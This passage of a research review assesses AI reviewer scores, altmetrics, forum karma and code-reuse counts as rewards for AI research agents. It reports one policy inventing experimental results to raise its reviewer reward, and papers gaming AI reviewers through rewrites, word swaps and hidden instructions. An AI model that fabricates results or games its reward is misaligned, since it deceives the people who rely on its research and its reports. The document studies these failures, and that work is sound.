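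CycleReviewer matched ICLR's decisions on 74% of test papers, about as often as an individual human reviewer (75%). The policy's papers scored an average of 5.36 with reinforcement learning and 5.12 without it, compared with 5.69 for real accepted papers. When the policy wrote 100 papers and CycleReviewer picked the best, the average rose to 7.02.

Three human experts reviewed papers chosen in this way and gave them an average score of 4.8, which is 2.2 points lower than CycleReviewer's and below the 5.5 of a typical ICLR submission. Harsh experts can't fully explain that gap. Another system, the AI Scientist, had not trained against CycleReviewer as CycleResearcher had, and the experts scored its papers only 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did (3.6 versus 4.3), although those two scores may come from different papers. The experts saw only the selected CycleResearcher papers, so selection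 may have improved them somewhat, but much less than CycleReviewer's scores suggest.

To speed up training, Weng and colleagues also had the policy invent the experimental results in these papers. CycleReviewer could only score how convincing the results looked, so an invented accuracy of 99% could receive as high a reward as a measured one. Running real experiments would remove the worst of this problem, but the reward would still favour impressive results over accurate ones.

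### How reviewer models fail

Overall agreement with human decisions can hide the errors that matter most for training. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. They use an automated reviewer to compare versions of the system. They tested this reviewer on ICLR papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and compared it with the human committees in the 2021 experiment.

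| | Automated reviewer | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 17% | 52% |

The two have equal balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. But the automated reviewer would accept half of the papers the conference rejected. In a reward, this is the more harmful error, because a policy that writes thousands of papers will produce weak ones that score well.

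Huang and Zhou found the same leniency, but more extreme. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate the abstracts of all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions, and it gave a failing score to only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the threshold. It ranked the papers better than that figure suggests, so a developer who only compares papers with each other can tolerate some leniency.

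AI reviewers based on newer models still share biases. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude assess 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Averaging the scores of several AI reviewers would therefore make the result more stable but not much closer to human judgement.

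Baumann and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each paper using its AI review. The new versions contained no new experiments, yet AI reviewers scored them 0.45 points higher. Conferences allow this, since authors may use AI to improve their writing. Other researchers have raised scores by swapping words at chosen places, and some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, a practice conferences ban. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites tests in which entirely fabricated papers received scores high enough for acceptance. A policy rewarded for review scores could learn such tricks without any intention to deceive.

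Human committees now receive AI reviews too. A detection program classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. The AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers an official AI review without a score or recommendation that year, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). A model trained on recent decisions will therefore learn some of the preferences of other models. As with citations, using data from before 2023 would mostly avoid this.

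### AI-written papers in peer review

Human reviewers have also judged papers written entirely by AI. In the best-known case, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by the AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) first reported that one of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

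The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. It specialised in negative results, which the successful paper reported. People didn't edit the papers, but they chose the most promising output at each stage and checked that the code ran and matched the idea. The team judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

One success in three is therefore weak evidence of quality. If three papers each had the workshop's average 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. Three papers are also too few to show that the AI Scientist did worse than a typical author. The system dates from early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. A better test would be to submit a larger number of papers without choosing among them, then have other researchers rerun the experiments in the accepted ones.

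## Social media attention and altmetrics

Online attention arrives much sooner than citations or a conference's decision. *Alternative metrics in scientometrics* (Bornmann, 2014) reports that about 40% of tweets linking to a paper appear within a week of its publication. Altmetrics measure very different things, so a developer should know what goes into a score before using it.

### What an attention score counts

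The best-known composite is the Altmetric Attention Score, a weighted count from a company that tracks mentions of research online. The University of Adelaide's *Attention Score* lists the default weights as 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post, 3 for a Wikipedia citation and 3 for each source of policy documents that cites the paper. A Facebook or Reddit post adds 0.25, as a post on Twitter (now X) usually does, so one news story counts as much as 32 typical tweets.

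Suppose the lie-detector paper gets two news stories, one blog post and 40 tweets. Its score is $2 \times 8 + 5 + 40 \times 0.25 = 31$. The careful paper that shows such detectors fail gets 20 tweets and scores 5. The blog post would add 5 points even if it exposed the leaked test data, because favourable and critical mentions count the same. Altmetric warns that it "measures attention, not quality".

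Nobody outside the company can reliably recalculate the score. The Scholarly Kitchen (2021), a blog about academic publishing, complained that some papers' scores didn't match the published weights and that Altmetric had changed its documentation without announcing it. Altmetric replied in *A ‘no update’ update* that it had only corrected the stated weight of a tweet, from 1 to the more common 0.25. The actual weight runs from 0.25 to just over 1, depending partly on how often the account has posted about the same paper or website. The sources included in the score also change, and Digital Science's *Podcasts now count towards research impact in world first for Altmetric* (2025) announced that podcasts would count from October 2025. A developer should therefore store the count for each source instead of the composite score.

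### Saves in reference managers

The Attention Score leaves out saves in reference managers, programs that researchers use to store papers and format citations. Mendeley is the most studied. People save papers there as part of their own work, often because they expect to read or cite them, whereas a tweet takes seconds and may be meant for people who will never write a paper. A save is still ambiguous, since some people save their own papers or papers they never read.

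Tweets peak soon after publication, but saves take several months to build up, which reduces their speed advantage over citations. Saves are also less informative in computer science and mathematics, probably because many researchers there write in LaTeX, a typesetting system with its own tools for references.

### Correlations with citations

Bornmann pooled the correlations between altmetrics and citation counts from earlier studies. The average was 0.51 for Mendeley saves, 0.23 for saves in a smaller reference manager called CiteULike, 0.12 for blog posts and 0.003 for tweets.

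The correlation between tweets and citations is probably too low. Twitter was growing quickly when researchers collected these data, so newer papers had more tweets but less time to gather citations. This lowers the correlation even if, among papers of the same age, those with more tweets get more citations. In *Do Altmetrics Work?*, Thelwall, Haustein and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by comparing each paper only with the two published just before and after it in the same journal. They counted a success if the paper was above the average of those two on both tweets and citations, or below it on both.

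Excluding ties, 57% of the comparisons for tweets were successes, as were 59% for news stories and 60% for blog posts. If the earlier formula for pairs applied, 57% would imply a correlation of about 0.2, but this is only a rough guide because the counts are very skewed. Thelwall, Haustein and colleagues draw no conclusion about the strength of the relationship, and they left out papers with no mentions on the source in question.

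*Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* (Peoples, Midway and colleagues, 2016) later found a similar link in ecology. Among 1,599 papers, those with more tweets had more citations, even after accounting for the papers' age and journal impact factor. The effect of tweets was about a fifth as strong as the effect of age.

Attention also depends on where a paper appears. *Altmetric attention and citation performance in sport science* lists two journals whose papers had similar median citation counts (25 and 28) but very different median attention scores (74 and 9). A model that compared raw scores across these journals would mostly learn which one gets more publicity.

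### Correlations with expert ratings

Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues compared altmetrics with expert grades for about 67,000 articles from the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. In most fields outside the arts and humanities, Mendeley saves correlated with the grades almost as strongly as citations did. Tweets had an average correlation of 0.18 with the grades, so the more tweeted of two papers would have the higher grade about 56% of the time. Surprisingly, the Altmetric Attention Score, which measures only attention, did nearly as well as saves overall.

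These correlations are stronger than those from the 2014 exercise, where the average for tweets was 0.06. Altmetric only started in 2011, so its data on the 2008 papers in that comparison were probably incomplete. The newer figures also have limits. British researchers use social media heavily, so correlations may be lower elsewhere. Altmetric also had no record for the journal version of many computer science articles, sometimes because it had filed the attention under the preprint. A developer therefore has to combine the versions of a paper before counting its attention.

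*Do altmetrics correlate with the quality of papers?* (Bornmann and Haunschild, 2018) compares citations, Mendeley saves and tweets with ratings from F1000Prime, a service in which experts recommend papers after publication. Citations and saves were more closely related to the ratings than tweets were. Saves grouped with citations in the analysis, while tweets formed a separate dimension.

### Does promotion cause citations?

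If tweets correlate with citations, they can help forecast them, but their value as a reward also depends on whether they cause citations. Exciting papers might attract both even if tweets have no effect. A policy that learned to get its papers tweeted would then raise only its attention score. Researchers have tested whether tweets increase citations by promoting randomly chosen papers.

Two of these trials reported clear gains. In cardiology, Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues promoted a random half of 694 articles on Twitter and found that those articles received 12% more citations than the rest (confidence interval 8% to 15%). In surgery, Luc and colleagues had 13 accounts tweet four randomly chosen articles a day. After one year, citations had risen by 3.1 for the tweeted articles and 0.7 for the others.

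Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) explain in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* that both results are disputed. The cardiology journals made promoted articles free to read for 24 hours, which could have raised citations by itself. The analysis also didn't allow for how widely citation counts vary, and a reanalysis that did gave $p = 0.17$. If the estimate stayed at 12%, that implies an interval from about 5% fewer citations to 32% more, so the trial can't rule out zero effect. An outside reanalysis of the surgery trial found no benefit, but Luc and colleagues stand by their result.

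Branch and colleagues ran their own trial with 11 scientists who had between about 4,000 and 48,000 followers. Each scientist covered one life-science journal. Every month, a coordinator picked five recent articles at random from each journal. The scientist tweeted one in their usual style and did not tweet the other four, which served as controls. After ten rounds, the researchers had 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls, which they followed for three years.

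The tweets drew attention. On the day of the tweet, tweeted papers were downloaded 3.9 times as often as controls in the five journals with download data, and three years later their Attention Scores were 81% higher. Their citations were 7% higher in one database ($p = 0.26$) and 12% higher in another ($p = 0.16$), but neither difference was statistically significant.

Other trials have mostly found little effect. Branch and colleagues describe one in public health and one in headache research. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports a third, and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a fourth, known as #TweetTheJournal.

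| Trial | Articles | Follow-up | Citations of promoted articles, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | 2 years | Mean of 4.1 against 3.7 |
| Headache research | 48 | 2 years | 11% to 19% higher, depending on the database |
| Neurosurgery | 177 | 2 years | Mean of 5.4 against 7.1 |
| #TweetTheJournal | 162 | 1 year | Median of 1 in both groups |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | 3 years | Mean of 13.4 against 12.0 (Google Scholar) |

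Only the headache trial found a significant difference, in two of its three databases. It used a campaign of press releases, graphics and posts on several platforms. The neurosurgery trial used a single post from the journal's account. That post didn't increase downloads, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a paper does get attention.

The trial by Branch and colleagues was too small to establish their conclusion that the scientific literature seems resilient to attention gaming. They estimate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted articles to detect a real 12% gain and 770 to detect a 7% one. Together, the trials are consistent with either no effect or a small one of perhaps 10%. Even a 12% gain would hardly change the labels. By the calculation used earlier for failed replications, it would put a paper ahead of a random rival about 53% of the time instead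 of 50%.

In the #TweetTheJournal trial, promotion raised the median Attention Score from 1 to 4 but did not increase Mendeley saves. Saves therefore seem harder to inflate with publicity, although one trial of this size could miss a modest effect.

### Influential accounts in machine learning

The trials covered medicine and the life sciences, but machine learning researchers rely more on social media to find papers. In *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that post new papers to large audiences. Half of the papers appeared in their feeds within 24 hours of release.

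One study matched each paper that AK or Komatsuzaki shared on social media with an unshared paper from the same venue and year, with similar authors and a similar topic. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches, and for Komatsuzaki the medians were 31 and 12. Sharing by these accounts is therefore a useful predictor of citations, and it is available almost at once.

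It is much less clear whether sharing causes the citations, because the two curators choose what to post and may be good at spotting papers that people will cite. Weissburg and colleagues compared review scores to check for differences in quality and found no significant ones, but they had scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. Some matches were also loose. One paired a paper on how much training text language models memorise with a paper on data augmentation, which expands a dataset by altering its examples.

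They then tried to remove hidden differences between the papers. Let $Y$ be 1 if a paper's citations are above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the same for its review score. Their estimate of the effect of sharing is

$$E[Y - N \mid \text{shared}] - E[Y - N \mid \text{not shared}].$$

The correction is based on the assumption that sharing can't affect reviews, so any difference in review scores must come from the papers themselves. Without the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to have above-median citations. The corrected estimates were smaller but still positive.

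The correction only works if hidden traits such as novelty affect citations and review scores equally. That seems unlikely, because citations and scores are only weakly correlated among accepted papers. An exciting paper could get many more citations but barely higher scores, and the method would then attribute the difference to the tweet. Reviewers may also have seen the tweets. A trial like Branch and colleagues' would be far more convincing, in which the two curators posted a random half of the papers they had picked.

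### Moving platforms and automated posts

Most of these correlations describe Twitter as it was before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and its academic user base has changed since. Branch and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 9,200 scientists in which 54% had recently left the platform or cut back. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) finds that 18% of the academics it tracked moved to Bluesky, a rival service, including 15.7% of those in engineering and computer science. Followers and posting frequency on Twitter predicted migration better than academic credentials did, so the accounts that left weren't a random sample.

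Mention counts shifted quickly as users moved from X to Bluesky. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump to the White House?* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2025) followed 14,497 papers from January 2024 to March 2025. Weekly Bluesky mentions of papers in *Nature* rose from 440 to 1,412 within a few weeks of November 2024. X remained larger over the whole period, but from that November more users mentioned two information science journals on Bluesky than on X.

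Researchers have also found X harder to track since the sale, and counts from Bluesky depend on how mentions are collected. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues found mentions of 92% of the *Nature* papers when they searched Bluesky themselves, but only 51% through Altmetric, which at the time recorded only posts with a direct link. A model trained on tweets from 2021 would give inaccurate results on counts from 2026. Ranking each paper against others from the same month, separately for each platform, would partly fix this.

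Automated posting adds to social media attention. Altmetric gives less weight to accounts that keep posting about the same paper or website, which should limit simple bots. This would do less against many accounts that each post rarely, which AI agents could easily run.

### Using early attention in a forecast

Early attention is most useful for papers that are too new to have citations. A developer might use it to choose which of last month's papers experts should read, or to improve a forecast made from the text. If the text forecast has correlation $r_1$ with later citations, attention has correlation $r_2$, and the two have correlation $r_{12}$ with each other, the best linear combination has a correlation of

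$$R = \sqrt{\frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}}.$$

If $r_1 = 0.4$ and $r_{12} = 0.2$, the text alone ranks 63% of pairs correctly. Adding tweets with $r_2 = 0.2$ raises this to 64%, while adding saves with $r_2 = 0.5$ raises it to 70%. The gain from saves would probably be smaller in practice, since few people have saved a paper in its first weeks, and even smaller in computer science. Once a paper has a year or so of citations, they are likely to be the better input.

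Attention is a poor reward by itself. As with citations, a developer would have to train a model to predict it from text, and that model would learn whatever makes people share a paper. In February 2013, the PLoS article with the highest Altmetric score was a study of parasite eggs in human stool whose title was a crude joke. If the policy could post about its own work, it could raise its score without changing the papers, since even one tweet from a popular account can have an effect. Forum votes have some of the same weaknesses, but readers can at least vote a post down.

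## Forum karma and the reception of alignment research

Alignment researchers publish much of their work as forum posts, laboratory reports and preprints. These don't need to be accepted by a conference, and citation databases cover them unevenly, so acceptance and citations both miss part of the field. Forum posts do have karma, the weighted sum of readers' votes.

### Where alignment research appears

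The main forum for technical work is the Alignment Forum, whose posts also appear automatically on LessWrong, a larger site about reasoning and AI. Related work appears on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints. They found theoretical work mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in preprints. A reward based on citations would therefore miss much of the theoretical work, which is also the hardest to check in other ways.

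Formal publication has grown quickly since then. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers at ten publication venues in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of all accepted papers. But AI safety is broader than alignment, and a review of formal publications leaves out the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which covers only peer-reviewed work, acknowledges this gap and says it may also have missed important contributions by excluding preprints.

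In *An alignment journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) write that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities, and that workshops filter poorly. They say forums are fast but give "extremely uneven" feedback, and often only the most popular posts get a deep expert review. MacKinlay and Riedel are setting up a peer-reviewed journal for the field, so they have a reason to stress the faults of the alternatives. But if they are right about forums, low karma often means that no expert looked closely.

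A developer can make up for some of the missing citations by counting links between posts. Ten later posts that link to a post and build on its idea are much the same evidence as ten citations. Link counts also have the same problems as citation counts, since a link can be a passing mention or a criticism.

### How votes become karma

LessWrong's FAQ asks users to upvote a post if they want to see more of its kind, which is different from judging it correct. Users can cast a normal or strong vote, and the weight of either depends on the voter's total karma from everything they have posted. LessWrong's documentation, by jimrandomh and others, lists weights that also appear in the EA Forum's *Vote strength*.

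| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose someone posts the lie-detector paper on LessWrong. It gets normal upvotes from 25 users with less than 1,000 karma and 10 users with more, so its score is $25 \times 1 + 10 \times 2 = 45$. The careful paper that shows such detectors fail gets six strong upvotes, four from users with 10,000 karma and two from users with 1,000. Its score is $4 \times 9 + 2 \times 6 = 48$, so it ranks higher. Then one user with 25,000 karma strongly downvotes it, the score falls to 38, and the order reverses. The order of a matched pair based on these scores would depend on one person's vote, so a developer would do better to store the number of votes as well as the total score.

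Vote weighting was introduced partly to stop waves of new users from swamping the site, according to a reply in LessWrong's *Vote strength* discussion. It also makes karma harder to fake than a tweet count, because it takes ten new accounts to match one strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma. Very large weights are rare on the smaller EA Forum. Only four of the forum's top accounts had more than 10,000 karma when a user listed them in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*.

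The Alignment Forum scores articles separately from LessWrong. When a user with Alignment Forum voting rights votes on a cross-posted article, both scores change. The Alignment Forum score is probably the better signal for technical work because it excludes votes from LessWrong's general readership, but it comes from fewer people.

Karma also affects who sees a post. According to LessWrong's FAQ, its list of latest posts uses the ranking formula of the technology site Hacker News, which divides a post's points by a power of its age. If that power is 1.5, a two-day-old post needs $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$ times the karma of a one-day-old post to rank equally. Posts that get votes early therefore stay visible longer and collect more votes, which is another example of cumulative advantage. The exact numbers can change without notice, as *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) points out about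 Hacker News.

*Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* describes an algorithm that maximised a reception signal by choosing the posts LessWrong users were most likely to click on. At first it kept showing the same few posts, which were the most clickbait-like. LessWrong's developers made it rotate its choices and required half of them to be more than a year old. They kept the age rule even though it lowered the click rate.

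### Karma compared with later judgement

LessWrong runs an annual review in which users vote on posts at least a year after publication, when they have had time to see whether an idea was useful. *Voting results for the 2022 review* explains that a vote can mark a post as good (+1), important (+4) or extremely important (+9), and that each voter has a budget of 500 points. Of 168 eligible posts, 161 ended with a positive total, so the review mainly separates good posts from very good ones.

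The comparisons between karma and review results are informal spreadsheet analyses by forum users, and none were peer reviewed. For LessWrong's first review, which covered posts from 2018, one user found a correlation of 0.355 between karma and review votes, or 0.425 after excluding one post that users had heavily downvoted because of its author. By the earlier formula for pairs, these correlations imply that the post with more karma would do better in the review about 62% to 64% of the time. Another user noticed that the relationship was fairly linear up to about 150 karma and unclear above that, perhaps because very popular posts attract votes by being popular.

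*Karma Police* similarly compares karma with rankings from the EA Forum's review of its first decade, and concludes that karma "does okay". After an adjustment for the forum's growth, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, which corresponds to agreement on the order of 66% of pairs of posts. The analysis covered only the 371 posts with the most karma and gave any reviewed post outside that group a rank of 1,000, so a different choice of rank would have changed the correlation.

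These correlations could be too low, because reviews mostly include posts that somebody already thought worth considering. They could also be too high, because the reviews aren't independent of karma. People vote on what they have read, and they are more likely to have read posts with high karma. In LessWrong's first review, only users with at least 1,000 karma, whose ordinary votes count double, could vote. When the EA Forum asked users which posts from 2022 they had found valuable, it listed the posts in order of karma, and *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated* warns that this may have inflated the ratings of those at the top.

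There is even less evidence about soundness. In *Norms and features for the Forum*, technicalities (2022) read 20 randomly chosen high-karma posts on the EA Forum and guessed that about 30% of such posts (range 10% to 50%) have significant reasoning problems. This is one person's judgement, and without a sample of low-karma posts it can't show whether karma and soundness are related, but it suggests that high karma doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compares karma with one researcher's estimates of impact, but for only ten posts, all of which had won prizes.

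*Karma Police* also suggests ranking posts by forecasts of how they will do in the next review. A forecast is available long before the review, and forecasters would have a reason to discount popularity they expect to fade. Forecasting review results is close to what a reward model does, so a developer could train one to predict review votes instead of karma. The shortage of labels is a serious obstacle. The 168 posts in the 2022 review give $168 \times 167 / 2 = 14{,}028$ possible pairs, far fewer than Tong and colleagues used, and the pairs overlap because each post appears in 167 of them.

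### What users think karma rewards

The most common complaint is that karma favours posts everyone can follow. *Forum karma overrates some posts* argues that posts about the effective altruism community get too much karma because nearly every reader has an opinion on them. Suppose 1,000 people visit the forum. If 600 can follow a post about the community and 10% of those upvote it, it gets 60 votes. If only 50 can follow a technical post and half upvote it, it gets 25, although its readers were five times as likely to upvote it. Dividing votes by readers would correct for this, if a developer can get the page-view data.

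A commenter replied that the same post gave no examples of overrated or underrated posts. They also argued that community topics may deserve the attention, because improving a community can have real effects. This is a fair objection to calling the votes mistaken, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to reward technical research. The EA Forum gives community posts less weight when it sorts its front page, according to *Follow and filter topics*.

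Agreement and loyalty also affect votes. In one discussion of voting habits, a user said they generally upvote well-made points they agree with and sometimes use strong votes to support a person. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that weighted votes make this worse, because the most committed members of a group are the most likely to share its beliefs and also have the most karma. Posts that fit those beliefs therefore get an extra boost. In *Poll* (2025), a discussion of whether karma should increase voting power, Toby Tremlett disagrees. He thinks high-karma users mostly have good judgement about posts, and he rarely sees them use strong downvotes to suppress good ones, though both his argument and the opposing one rest on personal impressions.

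Karma also needs a correction for posting date. The forums have grown, so newer posts have more potential voters. The EA Forum introduced weighted votes in late 2018, and a commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* believes it never reweighted earlier votes. A score of 13 could have required 13 voters before the change but could come from only two today. Comparing each post only with others from the same month would remove most of this problem.

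### One random upvote

A post with high karma may be good, or it may have had a lucky start. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that they randomly changed the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. An extra upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. An extra downvote attracted more downvotes but also corrective upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out.

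The extra vote seems to have changed opinions. It could instead have drawn in people who were more inclined to upvote, but the researchers found little evidence of this (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The same groups of users gave a higher share of upvotes after seeing a positive score.

If the logarithm of karma has a standard deviation of about 1 across posts, a 25% boost would put a post ahead of a random rival about 56% of the time instead of 50%. This distortion is modest, but it could be larger on LessWrong. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, points out that LessWrong sorts comments by popularity, unlike the news site. A first vote on LessWrong can also be worth up to 16 points.

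However, the effect appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT or general news. Technical alignment posts may be more like the IT stories, and AI policy posts more like the political ones. An informal LessWrong test of whether early comments influenced a post's score was inconclusive. Glenski and Weninger cast random votes on new Reddit posts in 2013 and 2014, and Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that they saw a need for protection against people who manipulate such sites. The forums could settle the question for alignment research by running the same experiment or by hiding scores from a random half of readers.

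### Few voters with similar views

In a field as small as alignment, weighted votes from a small community may be an advantage, because a few well-informed readers may judge better than a large crowd. Many alignment arguments depend on years of earlier discussion, and most potential voters wouldn't know where the weak points are. Specialists can also respond to a post within days, and the most popular work gets deep scrutiny.

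The formula for averaging judges shows when this is true. Suppose ten specialists each judge a post with error variance 1, and a thousand general readers each judge it with error variance 4. If the errors of any two judges in the same group correlate at 0.1, the specialists' average has an error variance of $0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19$, compared with about 0.40 for the general readers' average. But if the specialists share so many assumptions that their errors correlate at 0.5, their variance rises to 0.55, and the general readers' average is more accurate. The specialists lose their advantage once their correlation passes about 0.34, if the general readers' correlation stays at 0.1.

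Nobody knows how strongly voters' judgments correlate, but there are reasons to expect a high correlation. Kirchner and colleagues found that a few prolific authors write much of the research, and many of the people voting on it have learned from the same posts. A commenter told MacKinlay and Riedel that even their announcement of the journal assumed the worldview of LessWrong's alignment community and might put off other academics. Voters may also work with a post's author, compete with them for grants or decide on their funding. Votes are officially anonymous, but on a small forum a sudden change of ten points can reveal who cast a strong vote.

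In LessWrong's second annual review, the site's team compared the votes of users with at least 1,000 karma with those of all voters and found no major differences among the top 10 or top 50 posts. This was an informal check on whether experienced users have unusual tastes, and giving their votes extra weight seems to do little harm there. But the result would look the same if newcomers had already adopted the community's assumptions, in which case neither group's votes could expose a mistake that both make.

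A developer can look for shared errors by asking specialists from outside the community to review a sample of posts. MacKinlay and Riedel plan to draw reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and have a reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. At the conference where they tested this, reviews and a summary cost about $850 per paper. At that price, reviewing 200 forum posts would cost about $170,000. Scoring every output in training this way would be far too expensive, but a sample of 200 posts would be enough to estimate how well karma matches expert judgement, which can't be estimated from the spreadsheets.

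## Code reuse and the uptake of methods

Getting someone else's code to work can take days, far longer than upvoting a post. People who put in that effort expect to gain something from it, so reuse should be better evidence of usefulness than a vote or a passing citation. Reuse also exposes some problems that readers miss. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes how Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with only 63.5% of them.

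Reuse doesn't expose every problem, since people could run the lie-detector paper's code without noticing the leak.

### Ways to count reuse

This table lists the main measures roughly in order of the effort behind each one. A repository is a project's folder of code on a site such as GitHub, and a star is GitHub's version of a like.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
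| Repository stars | GitHub's public records | People can star code they never run, and owners can buy stars |
| Forks (personal copies of a repository) | GitHub's public records | Many people never change or run their copy |
| Downloads of packages and models | Counts from the hosting site | Automated systems fetch the same file again and again |
| Dependent projects | The lists of required packages that projects publish | A popular library can install packages its users never asked for |
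| Use as a baseline in experiments | The text and tables of later papers | Authors may pick a baseline because it is easy to run or to beat |
| Use in deployed systems | Company documents and lists of software components | Most companies disclose little |

Stars and forks are the easiest measures to collect and the least informative. Hicsonmez and colleagues rejected both for their analysis because some repositories with thousands of stars contain no code, only an introduction to a paper.

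### Fake stars

Sellers offer GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, in which each repository got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

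The search flagged 6.0 million stars as suspected fakes. The owner of a repository with a few fake stars may not have bought them, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He et al. therefore kept only the 18,617 repositories where suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in at least one month and more than a tenth overall.

Nobody can check directly whether a star is fake, but 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The method also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. Some innocent projects probably remain among those flagged.

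Fake star campaigns grew quickly in 2024. In July, 16.7% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars had one. Most of the deleted repositories with these campaigns probably spread malware, which wouldn't affect a reward for research. But among the surviving repositories that He and colleagues examined, AI projects were the largest category after spam, at 17%, and many of these belonged to academic papers or startups. The data end in December 2024, so the current scale is unclear.

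Buying stars would raise a reward based on star counts, but it seems to attract few real users. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for the same increase in real stars. After two months the association with fake stars turned slightly negative, perhaps because owners who buy stars also run worse projects.

Dependent projects are harder to fake than stars. He et al. found 738 software packages linked to the suspicious repositories. Half of these packages had at least 380 stars, yet 70% had no other package depending on them. The study did not compare them with ordinary packages, many of which also have no dependents, but the mismatch suggests that counting dependents is a useful check on star counts.

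Socket, a security company that worked with He and colleagues, also searched about two million lists of the components in its customers' software. Its tool raised alerts about fake stars for 283 of these lists. Such lists show what companies use, including in private software, but few people outside firms like Socket can see them.

### Downloads and default dependencies

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing trained models, shows each model's likes and its downloads over the past 30 days. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two across 66,909 models. One reason is that many downloads are automated. If a company's tests fetch a model 50 times a day, they add as many downloads in 30 days as 1,500 researchers who each try it once. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) warns about this inflation and points out that likes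 don't show how much people use a model. Likes are also scarce. Of the 967,002 models that were at least six months old and 300 megabytes in size, 93% had fewer than two.

Popular models had longer documentation and more code examples. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict popularity from features such as the number of files and the size of the model. Given one model from the top 10% by downloads and one from the bottom 80%, it ranked them correctly 86% of the time, although no feature measured how well the models performed. Good documentation makes a model more useful, and careful teams may write more of it, but a policy rewarded for popularity can learn to write documentation much faster than it can learn to build better models.

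Dependency counts can overstate use because they include people who install a method but never run it. If a library with 10,000 users adds the lie detector as a feature that installs by default, the detector gains 10,000 dependents, even if only 50 of them ever run it. A developer can avoid most of this error by searching for code that calls the detector directly.

Using a method as a baseline takes more deliberate effort, since authors have to run it on their own problem. However, a method that loses every comparison still counts as used each time, so a developer should record the result of each comparison as well as the fact that it was made.

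### Released code and citations

Machine learning papers with code tend to have more citations. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined 55,377 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and those with code had more than twice as many citations on average. Age doesn't seem to explain the gap, since papers with code had slightly less time to gather citations. About 39% of the 2021 papers had code, compared with 47% of the 2025 papers.

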